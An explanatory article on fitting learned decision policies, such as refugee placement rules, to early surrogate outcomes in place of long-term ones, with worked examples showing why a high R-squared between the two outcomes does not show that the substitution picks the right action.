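# Training decision policies on an early outcome in place of a later one, and what a high R-squared shows about the substitution

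## Why a decision policy may be trained on an early outcome

A learned decision policy is a rule, fitted to past records, that picks an action for each new case, such as which drug a patient gets, whether a subscriber receives a discount, or which town a newly arrived refugee moves to. The people who commission these rules usually care about a result that takes a long time to observe, such as five-year survival or lasting employment, so developers often fit the rules to an earlier result that correlates with it. The earlier result is called a proxy or, in statistics, a surrogate. The practice comes from medicine, where trials commonly rely on surrogates when the outcome of interest is rare or years away (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020, *Targeting for long-term outcomes*). People usually defend the substitution by citing a high R-squared between the two results, a number from 0 to 1 that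 is higher when the early result predicts the late one better.

### A placement rule for two towns

Suppose an employment service places newcomers in one of two towns, one on the coast and one inland, and wants them to work as much of the next three years as possible. The action A is the town, with A = 1 for inland and A = 0 for the coast. X is what the service knows before it decides, such as age, schooling and languages. The target outcome Y is the number of months a person works out of the first 36. The early outcome S is whether the person has a job 90 days after arrival.

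Suppose half of the newcomers speak the local language. Speakers work 24 months on average if they go inland and 18 if they go to the coast, while the others average 10 months inland and 14 on the coast. The treatment effect of inland rather than coastal placement is +6 months for speakers and −4 months for the others, for an overall average of +1 month. Each person receives only one placement, so the service can only estimate these effects by comparing similar people who went to different towns. That comparison is fair if past placements were random or depended only on characteristics in the records.

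Policy value is the average target outcome that would result if a given rule made all the decisions. Sending everyone inland has a value of 17 months, sending everyone to the coast 16, and sending speakers inland and the others to the coast 19. Nothing based on language alone does better than 19, so a service that sends everyone inland has a regret of 2 months per person. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*, write the value of a rule π, which returns 1 or 0 for each X, as

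V(π; Y) = E[π(X)·Y(1) + (1 − π(X))·Y(0)],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the months a person would work under each placement and E is the average over everybody. Put S in place of Y and the same formula gives V(π; S), the value of the rule counted in early jobs. Every rule therefore has two values, and the rule with the highest V(π; S) need not have the highest V(π; Y). If both towns have unlimited room, the best rule for Y sends inland the people whose effect on Y is positive, and the best rule for S sends inland the people whose effect on S is positive.

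An example with four people shows how R-squared is calculated. Two had no job at 90 days and went on to work 6 and 18 months. The other two had a job at 90 days and went on to work 18 and 30 months. Someone who guesses the overall average, 18 months, for all four makes squared errors of 144, 0, 0 and 144, which total 288. Someone who knows who had a job at 90 days can guess 12 months for those without one and 24 for those with one. Each guess is off by 6 months, so the squared errors total 144. Knowing the early outcome removes half of the squared error, so the R-squared is 0.5.

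### What waiting costs

Building the rule from Y means waiting for Y, so a service that judges placements on three years of employment can learn only from people who arrived at least three years ago. Yang and colleagues define an outcome as "long-term" if it arrives after the next decision is due. A firm that runs one campaign a year can plan its next campaign from one-year revenue but not from three-year revenue.

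In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) built placement rules for asylum seekers who arrived in the Netherlands between June and August 2018, with employment over two years as the target. Two-year records existed only for people who had arrived before June 2016. One-year records included arrivals up to June 2017, so a rule fitted to one-year employment could use another year of arrivals and data from a more recent labour market.

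Waiting for the later outcome also shrinks the sample. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) calculates this for a retailer's experiment in which customers enrol steadily and the outcome takes two weeks to observe. While enrolment continues, the share of enrolled customers with a complete outcome at week t is (t − 2)/t. At week 2.8, two sevenths of enrolled customers have a complete outcome, while website visits and first-day clicks are available for all of them. Similarly, four years after the placement service opens, with steady arrivals, a quarter of its clients have a three-year record and about 94% have a 90-day one.

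Training on old records does little harm when conditions are stable, but more when they change. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Swiss refugee-placement trial of 2020 to 2023, in which three-year results from the pandemic came too late to retrain the model.

### Four ways to deal with the delay

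A service in this position can wait, optimise the early outcome itself, optimise a prediction of the target, or model the delay.

If the service waits for Y, it doesn't need to assume anything about how S relates to Y. But it still relies on the old pattern of who does well where continuing to hold, and it has nothing new to act on until Y is recorded.

The simplest substitution is to optimise the early outcome by running the same procedure with S in place of Y. The service can do this even if it has never recorded Y.

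To optimise a prediction of the target, the service fits a model of Y from S and X on older records that contain both outcomes, then scores recent arrivals by their predicted Y, called the surrogate index. In the four-person example, a job at 90 days would count as 24 predicted months and no job as 12. With a single yes-or-no early outcome and no use of X, this only relabels S, so the resulting rule is the same as before. The prediction can change the rule when there are several early outcomes to weigh, such as hours, wages and language classes, or when an early job predicts a larger increase in Y for some people than for others.

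In the Dutch data, Bansak and colleagues compared this approach with waiting and with using the one-year outcome alone. The combined prediction had a mean squared error 20–25% lower than either alternative. In simulated placements, it also produced the largest predicted gain in two-year employment. The gain from the one-year outcome alone was slightly smaller, and waiting produced the smallest gain. These results support using early outcomes, but the case was favourable because the proxy makes up half of the target. The target was the share of time worked over two years, and the proxy was the share worked in the first of those years. A snapshot at 90 days has no such built-in link to three years of work.

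Modelling the delay keeps Y as the objective and treats results that have not yet arrived as missing data. Wu and colleagues assume that everyone has an early outcome, S, but only some people have a late one, Y. They also assume that, among people with the same X, action and S, whether Y has been recorded is unrelated to its value. The complete records can then be used to estimate Y for people whose records are incomplete. The early outcome makes the estimate more precise if it carries information about Y, but it never replaces Y. The model is fitted separately for each action, so it allows an action to affect Y in ways that S does not capture. The missing-data assumption is the weak point. When the people with complete records are those who came first, it requires early and late arrivals to be alike, and Chen lists seasonality and a changing mix of entrants among the possible violations.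 Yang and colleagues describe another version, common in marketing, which assumes a mathematical curve for how long customers stay and extrapolates revenue along it. This works even if nobody has ever observed the long-term outcome, provided the curve is right.

### Why practitioners choose the early outcome

Online platforms train decision policies on early outcomes mainly for speed. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The business results they care about are usually quarterly or annual. The participants agreed that running experiments long enough to see those results would be infeasible, so platforms usually measure the short-run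 effect and extrapolate.

In American refugee resettlement, the early outcome was often the only one recorded. The government divided arriving refugees among nine non-profit agencies, which placed them in local communities and had to report whether each refugee had a job 90 days after arrival. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (Bansak and Paulson, 2020) calls this the "key (and only)" outcome that agencies had to report, and therefore the natural one to optimise. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) points out that local offices collected it carefully because the government assessed the agencies on it every year. In 2017 one of the agencies, HIAS, began placing refugees with software called Annie Moore, which looks for the assignment that puts the most people in work soon after arrival.

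Congress's audit office, GAO, refers to an annual federal survey of refugees' longer-term outcomes, and according to the Migration Policy Institute's *What Drives Refugees’ High Poverty in the Early Years after U.S. Resettlement?*, official survey data cover up to five years after resettlement. But training a placement model requires outcomes for many individual refugees in every possible location, and the agencies' own files had those only for day 90.

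Early work was also partly a goal in its own right. The refugee-assistance statute, as published by govinfo, states Congress's intent that employable refugees be "placed on jobs as soon as possible after their arrival". An agency with only this goal doesn't have to justify using S in place of a later outcome, because S is its target. The substitution needs justification when someone presents a gain at 90 days as a gain in long-run integration. The Migration Policy Institute lists pressure to find work quickly among the barriers that steer refugees into low-wage work.

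President Trump halted refugee admissions by executive order in January 2025, and in December the National Immigration Forum (2025) described resettlement as largely stopped. The algorithms and research built on the 90-day measure are still the clearest example of a policy whose designers had little choice about which outcome to train it on.

*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known of these algorithms. It uses a separate model for each location to predict a refugee's chance of having a job at 90 days. It then combines the predictions for each family and searches for the assignment with the highest total across families that keeps every location within its capacity. For 919 refugees who arrived in the third quarter of 2016, predicted employment was 34% under their actual placements and 48% under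 the algorithm's.

Even this gain in the early outcome is disputed. An optimiser favours the placements with the highest predicted outcomes, and those predictions are high partly because of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated a resettlement system in which no placement could affect employment, and evaluations that relied on the model's own predictions still reported improvements. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) responded with estimates that also use the actual outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. In a replication of the original set-up, three such estimates put the gain between 9.6 and 14.2 percentage points, compared with 13.2 from the model alone. Two of the three confidence intervals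 included zero, though most of the paper's other variants were statistically significant. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and all of these figures concern day 90.

### The inference from early to late

To get from day 90 to year three, a designer has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The early and late outcomes correlate strongly.
2. So a rule that raises the early outcome also raises the late one.
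3. So the rule trained on the early outcome is nearly the best rule for the late one.

In the notation above, let π_S be the rule with the highest V(π; S) and π* the rule with the highest V(π; Y). The conclusion is that the regret, V(π*; Y) − V(π_S; Y), is small. The argument goes from a fact about people, that those who do well early tend to do well late, to a claim about actions, that the town which is better for early work is also better for lasting work.

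Bansak and colleagues argued in the 2018 paper that early employment is "often highly predictive of long-term employment", and that a model fitted to it can reflect recent changes sooner, "possibly" producing better placements. They called for research on which horizon works best. Their evidence for the correlation came from Swiss data in which people with a job at the end of their first calendar year were 62 percentage points more likely than others to have one at the end of the second, and 43 points more likely at the end of the third.

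Those differences are large, but they do not imply a high R-squared. For two yes-or-no outcomes, R-squared equals the square of the difference, here 0.43² or about 0.18, times the ratio of the early outcome's variance to the late one's. If fewer people had jobs in the first year than in the third, as is likely for new arrivals, and fewer than half had jobs in either, that ratio is below one and the R-squared is below 0.18. The paper gave no such figure for the American refugees, because the resettlement agency's records covered employment only at day 90. It had to rely on the Swiss figure, which came from a different country and used employment at the end of the first year, not at day 90, as the early outcome.

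## What the R-squared between two outcomes measures

If the R-squared in the Swiss data had been 0.90 instead of below 0.18, early employment would predict quite accurately which newcomers would be working later. A service could use that to identify the newcomers likely to be out of work later, but not to choose a town for them, because the R-squared comes from comparing people rather than towns.

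The statistic is called individual-level R-squared because it concerns variation across people. People vary for many reasons, such as age, health, schooling and luck. If the data include people who received different actions, the action is another reason, but usually a small one. Marketing researchers also distinguish variation across people from the effect of an action. Yang and colleagues cite work arguing that firms trying to prevent subscription cancellations should offer discounts to the customers whose behaviour a discount would change, not to those most likely to leave. An accurate forecast of who will leave does not identify the customers a discount would influence.

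### An R-squared of 0.90 and the wrong town

Let the service toss a coin to choose A for each newcomer, with 1 again meaning inland. The two groups are then alike on average, and any difference between their average outcomes comes from the town. Let U stand for everything that makes some newcomers more employable than others, and treat S and Y as scores on which higher is better:

S = U + A

Y = U − A + noise

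U has variance 100 and the noise has variance 10. Going inland raises everybody's early score by 1 and lowers their later score by 1.

For a straight-line prediction, R-squared (R² in formulas) is the squared covariance of the two outcomes divided by the product of their variances. A fair coin has a variance of 0.25, so

Var(S) = 100 + 0.25 = 100.25

Var(Y) = 100 + 0.25 + 10 = 110.25

Cov(S, Y) = 100 − 0.25 = 99.75

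R² = 99.75² / (100.25 × 110.25) ≈ 0.90.

Differences between people contribute 100 to the covariance, and the town contributes −0.25. If going inland raised the later score by 1 instead of lowering it, the covariance would be 100.25 and the R-squared 0.91. The R-squared therefore differs by about 0.01 between a proxy that leads to the right town and one that leads to the wrong town.

A rule trained on S sends everyone inland, with a regret of 1 per person. A rule trained on a prediction of Y from S still sends everyone inland. The regression line has a slope of 99.75/100.25, or 0.995, so the surrogate index shows a gain of 0.995 from going inland when the true effect is a loss of 1. A larger sample would make the service more confident of the gain without correcting the error.

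The same arithmetic works for any pair of outcomes. If an action moves S by d_S standard deviations and Y by d_Y, an even split between the two actions adds d_S × d_Y / 4 to the correlation. Two effects of 0.2 standard deviations therefore change the correlation by only 0.01, upward if they have the same sign and downward if they have opposite signs. The correlation can be 0.95 (an R-squared of 0.90) whether or not the signs match.

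Researchers planning clinical trials still use this kind of correlation to justify substituting one outcome for another. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, quote a kidney-disease protocol that used the stiffness of large arteries as its primary outcome and described it as a valid surrogate for cardiovascular disease and death. They comment that such observational evidence is not sufficient. They also cite an audit in which only 37 of 109 trial reports with a surrogate as the primary outcome discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

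### An R-squared of 0.10 and the right town

Now let the town matter more for early work, and let a great deal of luck intervene afterwards:

S = 2A + v

Y = S + noise

Here v, the ordinary variation between people, has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 18. The variance of S is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, the variance of Y is 20, and their covariance is 2. The R-squared is 2² / (2 × 20) = 0.10.

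The early score poorly predicts how any one newcomer will do. But the noise is unrelated to the town, so it cancels out when the service averages over many people. Going inland raises both scores by 2. The regression of Y on S has a slope of exactly 1, so the surrogate index also estimates an effect of 2.

| | R-squared of 0.90 | R-squared of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of going inland on S | +1 | +2 |
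| Effect on Y predicted from S | +0.995 | +2 |
| Actual effect on Y | −1 | +2 |
| Regret of the rule trained on S | 1 | 0 |

A team that picked its proxy by R-squared would pick the wrong one. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated selection can lead to the same mistake. A method that selects variables by regression may favour candidates that predict Y but that the action does not affect. For the placement service, a health check at day 90 might predict three years of employment better than an early job does, but still be useless for choosing between towns if health is the same in both.

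### How large an error a high R-squared leaves room for

A high R-squared does rule something out. Regressing Y on S splits each person's Y into a predicted part and a residual, the part that the regression misses. The action's effect on Y is the sum of its effects on these two parts. Someone who relies on S sees only the effect on the predicted part. The effect on the residual is m, for "missed".

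By the definition of R-squared, the residuals have a variance of (1 − R²) × Var(Y). If half the people received each action and the average residual differs by m between the halves, each half's average lies m/2 from the overall average. That gap alone accounts for m²/4 of the residual variance, and a part cannot exceed the whole:

m²/4 ≤ (1 − R²) × Var(Y), and therefore |m| ≤ 2 × sd(Y) × √(1 − R²).

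The table gives this limit in standard deviations of Y and in months, assuming that months worked out of 36 have a standard deviation of 12.

| R-squared | Largest effect the regression can miss | In months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.90 sd | 22.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.41 sd | 17.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 sd | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 sd | 2.4 |

In the two-town example, inland placement adds 6 months for speakers of the local language and subtracts 4 months for the others. If the figures in the table held within each language group, an R-squared of 0.99 would be high enough to guarantee the right town for both groups, but 0.90 would not be high enough for either.

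Many real effects are smaller than that. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over nine years, which is about 0.2 standard deviations, judging by the standard error and group sizes. In an evenly split experiment, a predicted effect of that size is certain to have the right sign only if the R-squared is above 0.99. Manyara and colleagues quote the planners of a walking trial, who wanted to be able to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. For a predicted effect of that size, the R-squared must be above 0.96.

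Companies that experiment on their users often find far smaller effects. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) concerns the case where effects are small relative to the differences between users. For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, the R-squared would have to exceed 0.99997.

These limits describe the worst case, in which the action accounts for all of the residual variance. An action rarely accounts for much of it. In the example with an R-squared of 0.90, the limit is 6.6 points but the regression misses 2.0 points, because the town accounts for only 9% of the residual variance. If an action accounted for 1%, the limit at an R-squared of 0.90 would fall from the worst case of 0.63 standard deviations to 0.06. The R-squared doesn't reveal this share, and estimating it requires data that record the action and the target outcome together,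 which a service that relies on a proxy usually lacks.

The limit also depends on the share of people in the data who received the action. If one in ten did, the 2 in the formula becomes 3.3. If nobody did, the R-squared sets no limit. The limit must also be looser for a policy that departs from past behaviour.

Athey and colleagues derive an exact expression for the missed effect, assuming that the relationship between the outcomes is the same in the historical data as in the experiment:

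missed effect = E[ D(S, X) × r(S, X)(1 − r(S, X)) / (e(X)(1 − e(X))) ].

D(S, X) is the difference in average Y between people who received A = 1 and people who received A = 0, among those with the same S and X. r(S, X) is the probability that a person with early outcome S and characteristics X received A = 1, and e(X) is the same probability given X alone, which is one half if a coin toss assigns A.

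In the example with an R-squared of 0.90, if an inland newcomer and a coastal newcomer have the same early score, the inland newcomer's employability must be a point lower, because the town added a point to that person's early score. The town also lowers the later outcome by a point, so D is −2. Knowing the early score barely helps predict who went where, so r is close to one half everywhere and the fraction is close to 1. The missed effect is therefore about −2, the gap between the predicted +1 and the actual −1. In the example with an R-squared of 0.10, D is zero, so there is no missed effect.

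R-squared does not appear in this expression and matters only because it limits D. When people with the same early outcome have nearly the same Y, those among them who received different actions cannot differ much in average Y. The fraction is seldom small, because that happens only when the early outcome almost perfectly predicts which action a person received. An action that moves S by 0.2 standard deviations explains just 1% of the variation in S, so S barely predicts who received it.

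The bound above is finite because R-squared adds information about the spread of Y around its average at each level of S and X. Athey and colleagues use only the average. They show that if Y can take any value and the action may affect it in ways that S does not capture, the effect could have any value. For yes-or-no outcomes, they get finite but wide limits without using the spread. With a year and a half of records from the job-training trial, the effect on employment could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

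### What inflates the number

Baseline traits raise R-squared because they drive both outcomes, and no placement can change them. A newcomer has the same age and schooling in either town. To see how much the early outcome adds, an analyst can predict S from X and Y from X, subtract the predictions, and compute the R-squared between what remains. For straight-line predictions this equals

(R² with S and X − R² with X alone) / (1 − R² with X alone).

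If age, schooling and language (X) explain 60% of the variation in months worked (Y), and adding the 90-day job raises that to 70%, the job explains 0.10/0.40 of the variation left after removing X, an R-squared of 0.25. A team measuring how well its surrogate index predicts Y would report 0.70, and would still report 0.60 if the early outcome were pure noise.

Suppose the service in the 0.90 example had recorded U before tossing the coin. It could then subtract U from both scores, which would leave only the effect of the town in S, and the opposite effect plus noise in Y. The R-squared would fall from 0.90 to 0.02, and the slope would change from +0.995 to −1, the correct value.

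But the service can only remove the influence of what it has recorded. If its records capture 80 of the 100 units of variance in U, the R-squared falls only to 0.64 and the slope stays positive at 0.98. The adjusted figure is more informative than the raw one, but it cannot rule out an unrecorded trait that influences both outcomes. Margueritte and colleagues note more generally that regressing Y on early outcomes gives misleading effect estimates when a baseline trait influences both.

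A more varied population has a similar effect. Adding four retired people, who have no job at day 90 and never work, to the four-person example raises the R-squared from 0.5 to 0.64. It rises because the early outcome helps distinguish retired people from job-seekers, although neither town would change anything for the retired people.

For the same reason, R-squared values from different populations are hard to compare. Suppose the errors in predicting Y from S (the residuals) have a standard deviation of 4 months in two groups. In a narrow group whose predictions also have a standard deviation of 4 months, the R-squared is 0.50. In a mixed group whose predictions have a standard deviation of 12 months, it is 0.90. Yet the largest effect the regression can miss is the same in both groups: twice the residual standard deviation, or 8 months. The residual standard deviation, in months, is therefore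 more useful to report than the R-squared.

Overlap inflates the number by arithmetic alone. In the Swiss placement trial, Bansak and colleagues measured the share of months employed over the first three years, so anyone who used first-year employment as a proxy for that outcome would be comparing 12 months with a total that contains them. Suppose each month were independent of every other and equally variable, with variance 1. The first 12 months would have a variance of 12, the total a variance of 36, and their covariance would be 12, because the only thing they share is the first 12 months. The R-squared would be

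12² / (12 × 36) = 1/3.

The first year would explain a third of the variance in the three-year total while containing no information about the other two years. Athey and colleagues note that, at the extreme, using all 36 quarters of employment in their data to predict average employment over the same 36 quarters gives a perfect fit.

Employment tends to persist from month to month, so in real data, part of the correlation between the first year and the 36-month total reflects that persistence. An analyst can isolate that part by correlating the first year with months 13 to 36 only, which excludes the shared months. Suppose months employed in the first year have a standard deviation of 4, months employed later have one of 8, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The first year then has an R-squared of 0.57 with the 36-month total and 0.25 with the later months.

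The early months count towards the target, so the overlap isn't merely an artefact. An action that adds a month of work in the first year and changes nothing later adds a month to the total. But agreement on the shared months isn't evidence about the rest. In the job-training trial, the programme raised employment by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters and by 6.4 over all 36. The average gain over the other 30 quarters must therefore have been about 5.3 points, less than half the early figure.

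### What the statistic is good for

R-squared can help a team discard proxies that are too weak to be useful, but the team also needs to know how strongly its actions move S. If all of an action's effect on Y runs through S, and the relationship is a straight line, the effect on Y in standard deviations equals the effect on S in standard deviations multiplied by the correlation. With an R-squared of 0.01, the correlation is 0.1, so an action that moves S by 0.2 standard deviations moves Y by 0.02, and few services would build a placement rule on an effect that small. In the example with an R-squared of 0.10, the town moves the early score by 1.4 standard deviations, so Y still moves by 0.45 standard deviations despite the weak correlation.

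R-squared is a poor way to choose among the proxies that remain. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) instead defines a proxy's quality by how closely treatment effects on the proxy track those on the long-term outcome. Agencies that decide which treatments to pay for have a similar order of preference. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted framework that ranks agreement between treatment effects in randomised trials first, correlation across patients second, and biological plausibility third.

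Passing the patient-level check also means little, because it is common. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, reports that candidate surrogates usually pass it but less often pass the check on treatment effects. The paper quotes the maxim "a correlate does not a surrogate make", from the statisticians Fleming and DeMets.

Once other evidence has shown that a proxy is valid, using it can make estimates more precise, but a high R-squared does not produce the largest gain. If the action affects Y only through S, variation in Y that arises after S is noise when estimating the action's effect. Predicting Y from S removes that noise, even for people whose Y has been recorded. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* that the gain in precision depends on the variance of Y that remains once S and X are known,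 so a more predictive proxy may bring a smaller gain. In their simulations, with 1,000 people in each run, the advantage of assuming a valid proxy grew as they added noise to Y.

When effects are small and the service already knows the relationship between S and Y from a large historical file, estimating the effect through S takes roughly R² times as many people as estimating it from Y directly. The proxy reduces the required sample by a tenth when R² is 0.90 and by nine tenths when it is 0.10. A high R² thus limits the damage from an invalid proxy, but it also means that a valid one adds little precision.

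The job-training trial shows that a surrogate index can make an estimate more precise but can also make it wrong. The direct estimate of the nine-year effect was 6.4 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Using six quarters of records, the surrogate index gave 6.1 points with a standard error of 0.6, half that of the direct estimate, though the paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard error. Using only one quarter, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which is four times as precise as the direct estimate but far too low.

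Checks on the data may not catch such errors. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, Chen found that the surrogate index was off by 25% and that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test comparing the index with a more robust estimate detected a problem in 11% of runs.

That more robust estimate puts a high R-squared to better use. The method, a form of prediction-powered inference, requires Y for some of the people in the experiment and a prediction of Y for all of them. It computes

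effect on Y among complete records + λ × (effect on predicted Y among everyone − effect on predicted Y among complete records),

where λ is a weight that the analyst chooses to minimise the variance. If chance alone decides whose records are complete, the two terms in brackets are equal on average, and their difference only corrects for an unrepresentative draw of complete records. A bad proxy then wastes effort but doesn't bias the result. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate from complete records alone shrinks by a factor of 1 − (1 − π) × R², where π is the share of complete records and R² is the value among people who received the same action.

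Even the proxy that led to the wrong choice of town works well here. Its R-squared within each town is 0.91, so with a fifth of the records complete, it would cut the standard error by almost half, and the estimate would correctly show a loss from going inland. The proxy with an R-squared of 0.10 would cut the standard error by only a few per cent.

The method is less reliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users from an advertising experiment in which few people bought anything, Chen found that its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. The method also requires some recorded values of Y under each action, so a placement service whose first clients arrived 90 days ago cannot use it yet.

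## When an early outcome can stand in for a later one

A placement service with no three-year records of its own can estimate the town's effect on three years of work if it assumes that the town affects that work only through the early outcome. Statisticians working on clinical trials worked out what this assumption requires, and economists later developed an estimation procedure that relies on it.

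### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter definition of "surrogate" than colleagues who asked mainly for a strong correlation. Under this definition, an early outcome S is a surrogate for a later outcome Y if a test of whether the treatments differ in S is also a valid test of whether they differ in Y. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, not its size, because Prentice thought a qualitative requirement would be easier to apply.

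The working version of the criterion is that, given a patient's history of S, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. S must also predict Y, and the treatment's effects on S must not cancel out in their consequences for Y. The core of this is surrogacy, the condition that A carries no further information about Y once S and X are known. For averages, it means

E[Y | A, S, X] = E[Y | S, X].

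If surrogacy holds, two newcomers of the same age, schooling and languages who both have a job at day 90 should get the same forecast of how long they will work, even if one lives inland and the other on the coast.

Prentice's main example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a trial of breast cancer screening counts diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it rarely kill, but narrow enough that, once a woman has the diagnosis, earlier screening makes no further difference to her risk of dying. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

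A surrogate in this sense is also specific to the treatments being compared. Prentice notes that blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, an early job might be an adequate surrogate for comparing two towns with similar employers but useless for comparing a town against a year of language classes.

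### What the regression test can and cannot detect

The usual reason to expect surrogacy is full mediation, which means the action changes Y only by changing S. If the town affects later work only by making an early job more or less likely, then people with the same early outcome have the same prospects in both towns, provided they are alike in everything else that affects Y.

That proviso fails when an unrecorded trait drives both outcomes. Chen gives a minimal example, in which U is the trait:

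S = A + U

Y = S + U.

Going inland raises S by 1, which raises Y by 1. The town affects Y only through S, so mediation is complete. The obvious test for this is to regress Y on S and A and check whether the coefficient on A is zero. But U equals S − A, so Y = 2S − A, and the coefficient on A is −1. An analyst would wrongly conclude that living inland directly harms people. As in the example with an R-squared of 0.90, inland newcomers have a lower U than coastal ones with the same early score. Holding S fixed therefore links the town to U, even though the coin toss had made them independent.

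Surrogacy does fail, even though the analyst's explanation is wrong. If U has a variance of 1 and a coin toss assigns the town, regressing Y on S alone gives a slope of 1.8, so the predicted effect is 1.8 when the true effect is 1.

The trait can also mask a direct effect. Suppose living inland adds a further point to later work, so that Y = S + U + A. Then Y = 2S exactly, and the coefficient on A is zero, although half of the town's effect of 2 bypasses the early outcome. Predicting from S happens to give the right answer for this action, but it would give the wrong one for a job-search course that only raised S by 1, because the prediction would be 2 and the true effect 1. A zero coefficient therefore supports surrogacy for the actions in the data, but not the causal assumptions that would justify extending it to a new action.

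David McKenzie gives a realistic example in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*. Some young women in Jordan always work, some never do, and some work only if an employer receives a wage subsidy for them. Suppose the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%, and subsidised jobs have no lasting effect on employment. In records from before the subsidy, employment at 24 predicts employment at 30 perfectly, with an R-squared of 1. The subsidy raises employment at 24 by 20 percentage points, so the predicted gain at 30 is also 20 points, but the true gain is zero. The prediction is wrong because surrogacy requires that later employment not depend on how a person got the early job, and here it does.

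The regression test requires data on A, S and Y for the same people, and a team with such data from an experiment could measure A's effect on Y directly. Manyara and colleagues consider Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### Building the surrogate index

Athey and colleagues start from two datasets. A historical file contains S, X and Y but need not record the action. An experiment contains A, S and X but not yet Y. The procedure has three steps:

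1. In the historical file, estimate μ(S, X), the average Y of people with a given early outcome and given characteristics.
2. Assign each person in the experiment the predicted outcome μ(S, X), which is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index under A = 0 from the average under A = 1.

In the four-person example, having a job at day 90 predicted 24 months of work, and not having one predicted 12. If 60% of inland newcomers and 50% of coastal ones have a job at day 90, the average prediction is 19.2 months for the inland group and 18 for the coastal group, so the estimated effect is +1.2 months.

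Three assumptions turn that figure into an estimate of the effect on Y. Leaving out X to keep the lines short, the average outcome if everyone received action a is

E[Y(a)] = E[Y | A = a] (randomisation)

= E[ E(Y | S, A = a) | A = a ] (averaging over S)

= E[ E(Y | S) | A = a ] (surrogacy)

= E[ μ(S) | A = a ] (comparability).

Randomisation makes the people in each town representative of everyone. Surrogacy lets the service use one prediction formula for both towns. Comparability, the condition that S and X predict Y in the same way in both datasets, lets it take that formula from the historical file. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as two forms of invariance, which require the relationship between the early and late outcomes to be the same across actions and across datasets, respectively.

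Comparability can fail because the labour market has changed since the historical records began, or because of an unrecorded trait. In the example where S = A + U and Y = S + U, the slope is 1.8 if half the people in the file went inland and 2 if nobody did. So the prediction formula depends on the share of people in the historical file who received the action, which the file may not record.

If the file records the action, a weaker assumption can replace surrogacy. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, analyse a version that predicts Y separately for each action, which allows the action to affect Y directly as well as through the early outcomes. This version requires that any unrecorded influence on who received which action be related to Y only through the early outcomes. They mention applications of surrogate methods to free college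 tuition, an agricultural monitoring technology in Paraguay and changes to Twitter.

### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on the Californian job-training trial. They used Riverside County, with 4,405 people assigned to the programme and 1,040 controls, as the experiment and set aside its long-term outcomes. The historical file covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and left out their programme assignments. The early outcomes were each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, and the target was average employment over all 36 quarters.

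The table shows the employment results in percentage points. The direct estimate of the nine-year effect was 6.4. The last column gives the coefficient on the programme from the regression test, which the researchers ran after restoring Riverside's long-term outcomes.

| Quarters of records | Average gain in those quarters | Nine-year gain from the index (standard error) | Coefficient on the programme |
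|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 (0.3) | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 (0.5) | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the direct estimate. Simply projecting the early gain forward would have given nearly twice the true figure. The index avoids this error because the historical file shows how often early jobs end.

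Part of the agreement is automatic because the target includes the first six quarters, but that accounts for only about 2 of the 6.1 points. For the other 30 quarters, the index implies an average gain of 5.0 points, and the actual gain was about 5.3. With only one quarter of records, the index implies an average gain of 1.0 point over the remaining 35 quarters, when the actual gain was 6.4.

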